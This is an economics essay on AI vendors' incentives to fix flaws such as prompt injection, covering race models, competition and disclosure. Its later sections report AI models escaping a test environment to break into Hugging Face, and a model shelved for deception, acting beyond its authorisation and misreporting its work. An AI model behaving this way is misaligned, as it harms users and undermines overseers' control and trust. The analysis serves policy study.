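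Giving an AI tool more access raises the expected harm from a flaw, because a successful attack does more damage and attackers have more reason to try. CyberScoop explained in its coverage of OpenAI's browser agent that a tool that can reach email, documents and web services may be a more valuable target than a chatbot that only answers questions. OpenAI also wrote that the agent becomes a higher-value target as it helps its users do more.

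A vendor can usually choose from more than one fix, and the options differ in how much function they remove. The table gives invented figures for the email assistant, in millions of dollars, again assuming the vendor bears a tenth of the harm.

| Change to the assistant | Harm prevented | C | F | Net for the vendor | Net for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out messages that resemble known attacks | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.1 | +2.8 |
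| Ask the user to approve every outgoing message | 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | +5 |
| Block shared files while it handles outside mail | 10 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +8 |

The vendor would install the filter, which is the least valuable option for society but the only profitable one for the vendor. It could then truthfully announce that it had acted on the flaw. Installing the filter would also make the stronger measure, blocking the files, less attractive to the vendor. Because the filter would already prevent $3 million of the harm, blocking the files would prevent only $7 million more. The vendor would then lose $1.3 million by blocking them, up from $1 million without the filter, although society would still gain $5 million.

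According to the blog post, filtering out a specific prompt creates an illusion of security because researchers find another that works, often on the same day. This is a fair criticism of blocking one wording at a time. It would be too pessimistic if applied to training, since some models resisted injections much better than others in the *DTap* tests.

In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. It also called the flaw a "long-term AI security challenge" that would require the company to keep strengthening its defences, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. OpenAI was optimistic that responding quickly to new attacks could "continue to materially reduce real-world risk over time", Gizmodo reported.

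If OpenAI is right, C is a recurring expense. A defence that costs $1 million and works for only a year before attackers adapt must prevent enough harm in that year to justify the expense. This makes each defence less attractive to a company that bears only a small share of the harm. It also favours measures that attackers can't get around by rewording a message, such as restrictions on access, but these measures have a high F. A company that fears losing customers to less restricted rivals will estimate F to be even higher.

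A public admission of this kind can also raise or lower s. Buyers who believe that every assistant has the flaw may not blame their own vendor for a leak. But the warning also gives them a reason to ask how the vendor limits the damage, and makes it harder for the company to claim later that nobody could have known.

### When leaving a flaw alone is reasonable

Some flaws are not worth fixing even when everyone's losses are counted. For society, the same rule applies with s set to 1, so a fix is worthwhile only if H exceeds C + F, where F is now the value that everyone loses.

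A fix can cost more than the harm it prevents if it removes a function that buyers value. If most buyers wanted the assistant mainly for its file search, and blocking shared files therefore destroyed $12 million of value, the change would cost $13 million in total and prevent $10 million of harm. Society would be better off with the flaw than with this fix, although one of the weaker measures might still be worth taking.

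A fix also prevents less harm if the flaw will soon be removed anyway. Suppose the $10 million of harm would build up evenly over a year, but a new version of the model, due in a month, will remove the flaw. An immediate fix would prevent only about $830,000 of harm and would still cost $2 million. The argument for waiting depends on the new version arriving on time and working, and vendors tend to be optimistic about both.

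Sometimes no affordable amount of spending makes much difference. Gordon and Loeb found that, under their second formula, a firm should spend nothing to protect information that is already very safe or extremely exposed. In their example, with a potential loss of $400,000, the best amount to spend is zero when fewer than about 10% or more than about 70% of attacks would succeed. They mention a company trying to sell one of its divisions, where so many people know about the plan that keeping it even moderately secret would cost too much. The equivalent for AI might be a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to reveal something anyone can find with a search engine.

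A company also has a limited number of engineers. If the same team could prevent $10 million of harm by repairing one flaw or $30 million by repairing another, it should start with the $30 million flaw. The other will stay open for a while, even though repairing it is worth the cost. Readers therefore can't tell from a list of open flaws whether the company chose well unless they also know what the engineers were doing instead.

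These are good reasons, but a company that bears little of the harm is badly placed to judge when they apply. If C + F is $2 million, society should want the email assistant fixed whenever the fix would prevent more than $2 million of harm. A vendor that bears a tenth of the harm will act only above $20 million, because below that the fix would cost it more than it saves. When such a vendor leaves a flaw open, outsiders learn only that it probably expects less than $20 million of harm. GitHub may have been right that the prompt injection Tenable reported was not a security issue, but its willingness to leave a flaw alone would be weak evidence of that.

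The vendor also has little reason to find out how large the harm is. Suppose it could pay for a study to learn whether the flaw would cause $3 million of harm or $15 million. It would leave the flaw open in either case, so the study would waste its money. The answer matters more to society, because the fix would have a net benefit of $1 million in one case and $13 million in the other.

Very large harms make the problem worse, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a vendor worth $50 million sells a product that could do $1 billion of damage, its share of that loss cannot exceed 5%, however strict the law. Gordon and Loeb's model and Tsoy's both exclude catastrophic losses, so neither is much help where the company's judgement is least reliable.

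Outside critics have the opposite bias. A researcher who reports a flaw doesn't have to fix it or do without the lost function, and may gain a reputation from the report, so almost any repair will look worthwhile. The wholesaler can weigh the two sides better, because it would lose documents in an attack and would miss the file search if the vendor removed it. The blog post makes a similar case for letting users choose how much risk to accept for a more powerful agent. To make that choice, users would need to know how often attacks succeed. Even then, the wholesaler would be choosing partly on behalf of the restaurant owner, who gets nothing from the file search and whose bank details are in the files.

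## Competition and the pressure to release

A rival can make delay much more expensive. The decision rule includes this cost in F, the revenue lost to a fix.

Suppose the vendor of the email assistant discovers a flaw just before launch and needs two months to fix it. It will pay for the fix either way, so it only has to decide whether to launch before or after the fix. Launching before the fix would cause $4 million of harm over the two months, and the vendor would bear a tenth of that, or $400,000. Six hundred companies are ready to buy, and each would bring in $200 of profit a month.

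With no rival, all 600 companies wait, and the delay costs the vendor two months' profit, or $240,000. Launching with the flaw would cost it $400,000, so it fixes the flaw first. If 200 of the companies instead buy a rival's assistant and keep it for three years, the vendor loses $1.44 million on them and $160,000 on the 400 that wait. Delay then costs $1.6 million, so the vendor launches with the flaw.

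The cost of the delay depends largely on how long those 200 companies stay away. If they came back as soon as the vendor launched, the delay would again cost only $240,000. Delay is most expensive when customers can leave easily but seldom return, perhaps because their staff have got used to the rival's product and connected it to their files.

Competition can also push vendors to invest more in safety, as it does in Tsoy's model. But safety training takes no time in that model, so a careful vendor never launches late. When safety work does take time, competition can push vendors to invest less in it.

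### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled an extreme case in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and only the winner gets to build it. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

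score = capability − safety

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

In an example with µ at 2 and e at 1, two teams know each other's capabilities. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.1. If both take full precautions, A wins by 0.5 to 0.1 and nothing goes wrong. But B gains nothing from A's success. By cutting its safety to 0.5, B would win by 0.6 to 0.5 and have an even chance of success. A can respond by cutting its own safety, and the two can keep undercutting each other until A's safety is down to 0.4. A's score is then 1.1, which B cannot beat even with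 no precautions. A still wins, but the chance of disaster is now 60%.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to all possible capabilities, with µ still at 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
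| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The danger rises with the number of teams in every row. When capabilities are public and e is 1, the winner's level of safety can be no higher than its lead over the second team. That lead averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five, because the top two teams are usually closer together when there are more teams.

When teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', extra teams raise the danger for another reason. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point, however many rivals it has, but accepts an extra 1% risk of disaster if it wins. With two teams, each wins half the time, so at full safety the gain and the added risk cancel out and neither team has a reason to cut. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time and so faces the added risk less often, and the teams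 keep cutting until their safety falls to 0.4.

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because a team can use it to work out what cutting safety would achieve. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win, so the leader has to cut safety first to stay ahead. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can only guess whether cutting safety would change the result.

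Both findings have exceptions. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals, so extra teams can make the race safer when µ is high. With µ at 10 and e at 1, the formulas give a 1.3% chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5% for five. When both µ and e are low, the race can also be safer if teams know everyone's capabilities than if they know only their own.

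### What the result depends on

The model's result depends heavily on its assumption of a single prize, but real developers compete repeatedly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, added two smaller releases later that month, and was preparing another model for October, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). A company that loses one round can win the next, so each launch is worth much less than the prize in the model. But a company that delays for two months in such a market may fall a version or two behind.

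Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every precaution slows a team down. If some safety work makes the product better, a team doesn't have to choose between that work and winning.

The winner in the model also cannot release its AI and repair it afterwards, as vendors of ordinary software routinely do. Repairing a product after release limits the harm from an early launch, but it makes launching early more tempting because the company can promise a fix later.

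Finally, the model assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. That may be true of a catastrophe, but not of the email assistant. If the assistant leaks documents, the vendor's rivals lose nothing and may gain its customers, which gives the vendor more reason to be careful than a team in the model. But much of the harm falls on people like the restaurant owner, which gives the vendor less reason to be careful.

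*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors will race however large the risk of a shared disaster. In its model, the winner gains a large advantage and the players act as if the risk did not exist, because a company that holds back gives up the prize but can still suffer a disaster that its rival causes. By contrast, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. Models like these can show that a race to the bottom is possible, but their conclusions depend on payoffs that are very hard to measure, so the behaviour of actual developers is better evidence.

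### Shorter tests and conditional promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was spending less time on safety tests. The Decoder described the company's reviews as significantly shorter than they had been since the release of GPT-4. It quoted Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, as saying that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that the company was relying more on automated tests to develop products faster, but still used human testers.

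OpenAI's reply is reasonable about the tests themselves, since a shorter test may be just as thorough if a program can run in an afternoon what used to take testers a week. But people also need time to fix what the tests find. If a test reveals a flaw the day before a launch, the company may have to choose between releasing the model with the flaw and missing the date. Testing has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect when they are being tested, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

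The same month, OpenAI revised its *safety framework*, the Preparedness Framework. A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI added that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the change in requirements publicly, check that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

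The case for the clause is strongest for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing. This argument doesn't apply to prompt injection, because OpenAI's safeguards protect the people whose email its agent reads, however careless a rival is. And if every developer adopted such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their rules. Each company could stay slightly more protective than the least careful one and still end up with much weaker safeguards than it started with. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar process, in which each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others.

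The people who would decide on safeguards also have to worry about competitors. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In the race model, a company that stops alone does lose its place to less careful rivals, but it also makes the race safer, which the usual argument for such a change denies. In the worked case, if team A had insisted on full precautions, team B could have won with a safety level just under 0.6. The chance of disaster would then have been about 40% instead of 60%, because B would no longer have needed to cut its precautions so far to win.

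This result depends on the two teams caring equally about avoiding disaster. A developer that thinks its rivals are reckless will expect them to take few precautions whether or not it competes, so staying ahead could be the safer course. But every developer has a reason to think its rivals are reckless.

By August 2026 Anthropic was giving a different reason for continuing. It said that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It also said that its commitment to developing AI safely had not changed. Whether a pause is unnecessary on these grounds depends on how well the safeguards work, not on what Anthropic's rivals do. But in November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the statement's organisers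 cited the February decision, The Next Web reported.

### Releases that developers held back

OpenAI did slow down that August after two problems, although Anthropic had just said that it did not need to. In July, some of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI then found it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at that level needs safeguards even during development.

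OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and tightened the isolation of its research systems, at "great cost and delays to frontier research". It expanded its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

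So a leading developer accepted a large cost while its main rival carried on, which shows that competitive pressure does not always prevail. But the pause was short, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following month. The company also had its own reasons to pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have followed without a pause. Developers compete for researchers as well as customers, and a reputation for carelessness can make researchers harder to recruit and keep.

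In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. It did so because its researchers had raised concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cited The Wall Street Journal. The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked for without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also mentioned how the model reported its work to users, in a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

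This was a demonstrated risk. OpenAI's own staff found it before any customer could complain, and the company cancelled the release because of it. This is the best evidence here that internal tests can change a decision. But OpenAI had less to lose by cancelling than a company whose current product was a year old. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so its customers already had a new model to use. Another, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

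OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. The company now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A developer has an interest in presenting itself as careful, and outsiders can't easily tell how much earlier a model would otherwise have been released. The cancelled October launch is more convincing evidence of delay because it had a date.

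OpenAI may have cancelled the model partly to satisfy buyers. A company that gives work to an agent wants to know whether it kept to its task and reported its work truthfully. If an agent saves an employee five hours a week but she spends three of them checking what it did, the net saving is only two hours. Fixing the flaws that make this checking necessary makes the product more valuable, so F is negative and competition encourages the repair. Cancelling one model doesn't prove that buyers pay more for reliability, since OpenAI may have been more worried about another incident like the one at Hugging Face. But it does suggest that competition is more likely to lead companies to fix flaws that customers soon notice, such as ignoring instructions, than flaws they may never notice, such as leaking a stranger's bank details.

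Some developers have also acted on risks that nobody had fully demonstrated. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Companies can do this more easily when a safeguard doesn't delay the launch or make the product worse for ordinary users.

### Calls for a common pace

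If each developer would slow down provided the others did too, they have a collective problem, and a rule binding them all could leave every one of them better off. Many people inside the companies seem to see it this way. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The leading companies also signed up, according to Axios. The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in September in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures.

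Amodei gave details of the proposed law in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and says its own pause hurt its competitive position. Elsewhere, OpenAI has said it will press for international agreement on "when and how development should slow or stop".

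These statements are good evidence that developers feel the pressure, because the developers are admitting that they might not be careful enough if left to compete. The statements are weaker evidence of what the companies would give up, because a company gives up little by calling for a rule until somebody passes it, and can meanwhile use the lack of a rule to explain why it hasn't slowed down. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote that pacing means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. Freedman told Axios that the strength of these efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends.

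The main objection is that such rules would protect the companies that asked for them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The concern is serious. If assessments and outside tests cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The smaller company might give up, leaving the larger one with less competition.

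A rule can both protect incumbents and reduce danger. In most versions of the race model, fewer teams mean less risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. But fewer competitors also leave buyers with fewer alternatives when a vendor neglects a flaw, and the risk of losing buyers is one reason vendors are careful. OpenAI writes that competition "gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power".

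A common pace would also need a common measure of progress. As a step towards such a measure, OpenAI has decided to publish how well its models predict text over time. Armstrong and colleagues' result is a reason for caution, because publishing progress lets each company see how far behind it is. But secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. Publishing is therefore safest when it is accompanied by a binding rule.

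The effect of such a rule on competition would depend on its details. A waiting period that applies only to the most capable models would restrain the leaders and give smaller companies time to catch up. Testing requirements that apply to everyone would fall hardest on smaller companies and help the leaders stay ahead. OpenAI's proposal does not specify the threshold at which its first check would apply or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

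## What buyers cannot see

Competition rewards careful vendors only if buyers can recognise them. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show what can happen when they can't. Owners know from driving a car whether it is a "lemon" (a bad car), but buyers don't, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, so most of the cars on sale are lemons. Akerlof shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution to its field.

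In a market for lemons, buyers cannot tell good products from bad, so bad products drive out good ones. Suppose half of all email assistants are secure and worth $100 to a buyer, and half are insecure and worth $40. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $70. A secure assistant costs $80 to make and an insecure one $30, so the makers of secure assistants lose $10 on every sale and leave the market. Buyers then realise that only insecure assistants remain, and the price falls to $40. Nobody sells secure assistants, even though they are worth $20 more to buyers than they cost to make.

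Vendors of secure assistants could cover their costs if more of the assistants on the market were secure at the start. If q is the share that are secure, a buyer will pay up to 100q + 40(1 − q), which reaches $80 when q is two-thirds. But this market is fragile if vendors can change their products. Suppose seven of ten equal-sized vendors are secure, so the price is $82. A secure vendor that stopped paying for protection would save $50 per sale, while the average value, and so the price, would fall by only $6. An insecure vendor that fixed its assistant would spend $50 per sale to raise the price by $6, and its rivals would get the same $6 without spending anything. As Akerlof put it, the returns for good quality go mainly "to the entire group" of sellers.

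Akerlof also showed that a market can disappear when quality varies by degrees. In his example, car quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every sale would benefit both. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, which is worth only 0.75p to a buyer, so no car sells at any price.

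The market for AI has not collapsed in this way. The gap between the two models in the *DTap* tests suggests that products of very different quality sell side by side. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) also reports large differences in how safely leading models behave as agents. Some vendors have a reputation to protect, and buyers who want the most capable model may also get better security. The part of Akerlof's argument that best fits AI is that sellers gain little from improvements buyers can't see.

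The $100 and the $40 are values to the buyer. They leave out the restaurant owner's losses, so even a wholesaler who could see everything might pay too little for security.

### Why AI is a hard case

Buyers learn less about an AI system's defects by using it or having it inspected than they would about a car's. A car's owner finds out whether it is defective by driving it, and a cautious buyer can pay a mechanic to inspect it first.

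Serious failures can be too rare for a buyer to find. If 0.5% of malicious messages succeed against an assistant, a buyer who sends it 100 of them has a 61% chance of seeing none succeed. The buyer would have to send about 600 without a success to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.5%. To distinguish this assistant from a rival with a rate of 1%, the buyer would have to send more than 4,500 messages to each. Even then, the tests would cover only the kinds of attack the buyer had thought of.

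The danger also depends on where the buyer uses the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used AI agents, describes HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build their own agents from templates. The customer cannot inspect the model behind the agent it builds, and HubSpot cannot anticipate every way the agent will be used. HubSpot commissioned a penetration test of Breeze, but the Index found no published details of the test's methods or results.

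Automatic updates to a product like Copilot can introduce new weaknesses as well as fix old ones, so a buyer's tests can go out of date. A wholesaler that spent a month testing its assistant might end up with results that are accurate only for an earlier version.

Using the product may not reveal the flaw either. A customer could have lost data through EchoLeak and remained satisfied with Copilot.

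### An experiment with bad AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested how people choose among AI systems when some are bad. They recruited 330 people online, who each made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence. For each decision, participants could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A good system was right 90% of the time and a bad one 15%. Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time, based on earlier studies.

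Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Participants with no disclosure saw only the systems' names. Those with partial disclosure also saw each system's accuracy in tests, which was high for all the good systems and a third of the bad ones. That third had learned from poor data and failed on new cases. Each combination of disclosure level and number of bad systems had its own group of 50, making six groups. A seventh group, with 30 members and nine bad systems, had full disclosure. Its members also saw the quality of each system's data, so they could identify the good system with certainty. The ten systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

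The table shows how often, based on these figures, a delegated answer would be right if participants made the best use of what they saw.

| Bad systems out of ten | No disclosure | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 68% | 81% | Not tested |
| Six | 45% | 65% | Not tested |
| Nine | 23% | 34% | 90% |

With six bad systems, partial disclosure should make delegating a good choice for someone who is right 55% of the time, when it would otherwise be a mistake.

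Participants who saw only names learned surprisingly little, although they found out after each decision whether the answer was right. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. As a result, they delegated too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad.

Partial disclosure helped people choose better systems, though it did not make them delegate more often. With three bad systems, it raised earnings by about 36 coins for every ten decisions, equivalent to 1.2 more correct answers. With six, the gain was about 24 coins, and Erlei and colleagues conclude that partial disclosure offset the doubling of the number of bad systems. With nine, when three of the four systems with high accuracy scores were bad, the gain was only 8 coins, which could have been due to chance.

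Participants with full disclosure did much better, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could always pick a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30. They seldom chose a bad system when they did delegate, so they understood the information. Erlei and colleagues suggest that they may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI.

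A laboratory task about accuracy can show how people use incomplete information about quality, but it probably understates how hard it is for buyers to judge security. Participants got feedback at once, and a bad system gave the wrong answer 85% of the time. An insecure assistant may write good emails every day and leak a file once a year. If people learn so little from 30 rounds of immediate feedback, the wholesaler is unlikely to learn much from experience.

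The experiment is weaker evidence that disclosure would work as well in a real market. A low accuracy score always identified a bad system, and no vendor could choose which scores to publish. Prices were fixed and there were no live sellers, so the experiment could not show whether good vendors would leave the market. Participants also lost money through their own mistakes, whereas a leak may mainly hurt someone like the restaurant owner. A company with a security team may choose more carefully than a participant paid about £10 an hour to judge hotel reviews.

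### Why good vendors don't expose the rest

Economists call one reply to Akerlof "unraveling". A vendor with a secure product does not have to accept the average price, because it can show buyers its test results. Once it does, buyers think less of the vendors that haven't shown theirs, so the best of those has a reason to do the same.

Suppose four vendors of equal size sell assistants worth $100, $80, $60 and $40. Buyers know these values but not which vendor is which.

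| Vendors still silent | Most a buyer will pay a silent vendor | Best silent vendor's gain from revealing |
|---|---|---|
| $100, $80, $60, $40 | $70 | $30 |
| $80, $60, $40 | $60 | $20 |
| $60, $40 | $50 | $10 |
| $40 | $40 | Nothing |

The worst vendor never has to admit anything, because by the end its silence has told buyers what they need to know.

The cost of verification can stop this process early. If a vendor can convince buyers only by paying for an outside audit, and the audit costs $25 per sale, the best vendor still gains $5. The next would pay $25 to gain $20, so it skips the audit, and all three remaining vendors sell at $60. If the audit costs more than $30, nobody pays for one. A large vendor can spread the cost over more customers, but every vendor has to keep paying if each major update requires a new audit.

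Vendors can also publish only the tests that went well. Suppose an insecure assistant has a 20% chance of passing any one test. If its vendor runs ten independent tests, the assistant has an 89% chance of passing at least one, and the vendor can truthfully advertise that result. Staufer and colleagues found that 9 of the 30 agents they studied had published scores for capabilities such as writing code, but these agents often lacked published safety evaluations.

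Even complete and honest results are hard to compare without a common standard. A vendor that reports a 2% success rate for prompt injection may have a worse product than one that reports 10%, if it tested with weaker attacks. In September 2026, Allison-Hope and Wallace were still asking how companies could make their disclosures more consistent and comparable (*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*). The tracker that Whitehead describes should help buyers compare models. But the wholesaler is buying a product built around a model, and the vendor's choices about what the product can open and send also affect the risk.

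Unraveling also requires buyers to treat silence as a bad sign, and they often don't, even with simpler products. Erlei and colleagues review research which found that food companies with good products volunteered nutritional information, while those with bad ones often did not. Demand shifted when labels became mandatory, so shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about unlabelled food. AI buyers would find it hard to be stricter, because so many vendors publish so little.

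### What developers publish

The largest count of AI disclosures covers model cards, the documents that developers attach to the models they share. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected all 461,181 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116, or 14%, had a section on risks or limitations, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the site's default template unchanged. Removing other empty sections left 9,668 cards that described any risk, about 2% of the total. Only 2,672 of these had text that wasn't a copy of another card's.

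The share of cards with a risk section had been 17% in 2022. The share that described a risk fell much further, from at least 13% to 2%. The number of cards grew fourteenfold in those two years, and Rao and colleagues suspect that many newer models are adaptations of existing ones and that their developers reuse the original text, so the fall doesn't show that established developers stopped writing about risks. Models whose cards had original text averaged about 118,500 downloads each, so popular models may be better documented than the count suggests. But some of the text would not help a buyer much, such as a warning that a model "makes mistakes".

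*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 major developers on 100 indicators of what each had disclosed about its main model and its own practices. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score suggests that most of the others could disclose much more if they wanted to.

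The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, some became stricter, and the list of companies changed. Still, Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, while Amazon lost only 2 points, and stricter criteria alone can't easily explain that difference. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Companies also became less willing to take part, with 14 submitting reports in 2024 and 7 in 2025. Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy.

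A high score does not mean a model is safe, or even that buyers can judge whether it is. Most of the indicators concern other subjects, such as training data, energy use and customers. Developers tended to publish evaluations of their models' risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

The scores are some evidence against unraveling. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If buyers rewarded openness, at least one of the five should have tried to stand out. But the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do.

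Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of the 30 agents and found none in 135 of the 240 cases, or 56%. The share was highest for agents meant for companies, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Vendors of business products tended to offer certificates of compliance with data-security standards instead of tests of the agent itself. The wholesaler could read such a certificate and still not know how often its assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email.

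Staufer and colleagues found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a published evaluation of the whole agent and not just the model inside it. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight topics, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information on one. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. Some companies may share more with customers in private, for example on the forms that governments ask vendors to fill in.

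The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had already found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about their safety. The two editions used different criteria, so readers can't tell from their numbers whether disclosure has improved.

Disclosure was even rarer among Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had published results by launch, so the first buyers of almost every model had to choose without them. The companies may have run tests they didn't publish.

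### Do developers know?

When a test result is missing, it may mean the developer is hiding the result or nobody ran the test. Akerlof's argument applies only when sellers know more than buyers. He noted that trade continues if both sides share the same estimate of quality, even an uncertain one.

Suppose that vendors can't tell whether their own assistants are secure. Each assistant costs $60 to make, and half turn out to be insecure. Buyers still pay $70, vendors earn $10 on each sale, and nobody leaves the market. But if vendors published everything they know, it would not help buyers avoid the insecure assistants.

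Somebody would have to test the assistants first. If a test costs $5 per sale and a repair costs $20, a vendor that tests every assistant and repairs the insecure half spends an average of $15 per sale. It can then charge $100 instead of $70, but only if buyers believe the result. Otherwise it still gets $70 and has lost the $15. So buyers' inability to verify quality can also discourage vendors from testing for it. Vendors have even less reason to test if they can't make repairs, because the results would then raise the price of secure assistants and lower the price of insecure ones, leaving the average at $70.

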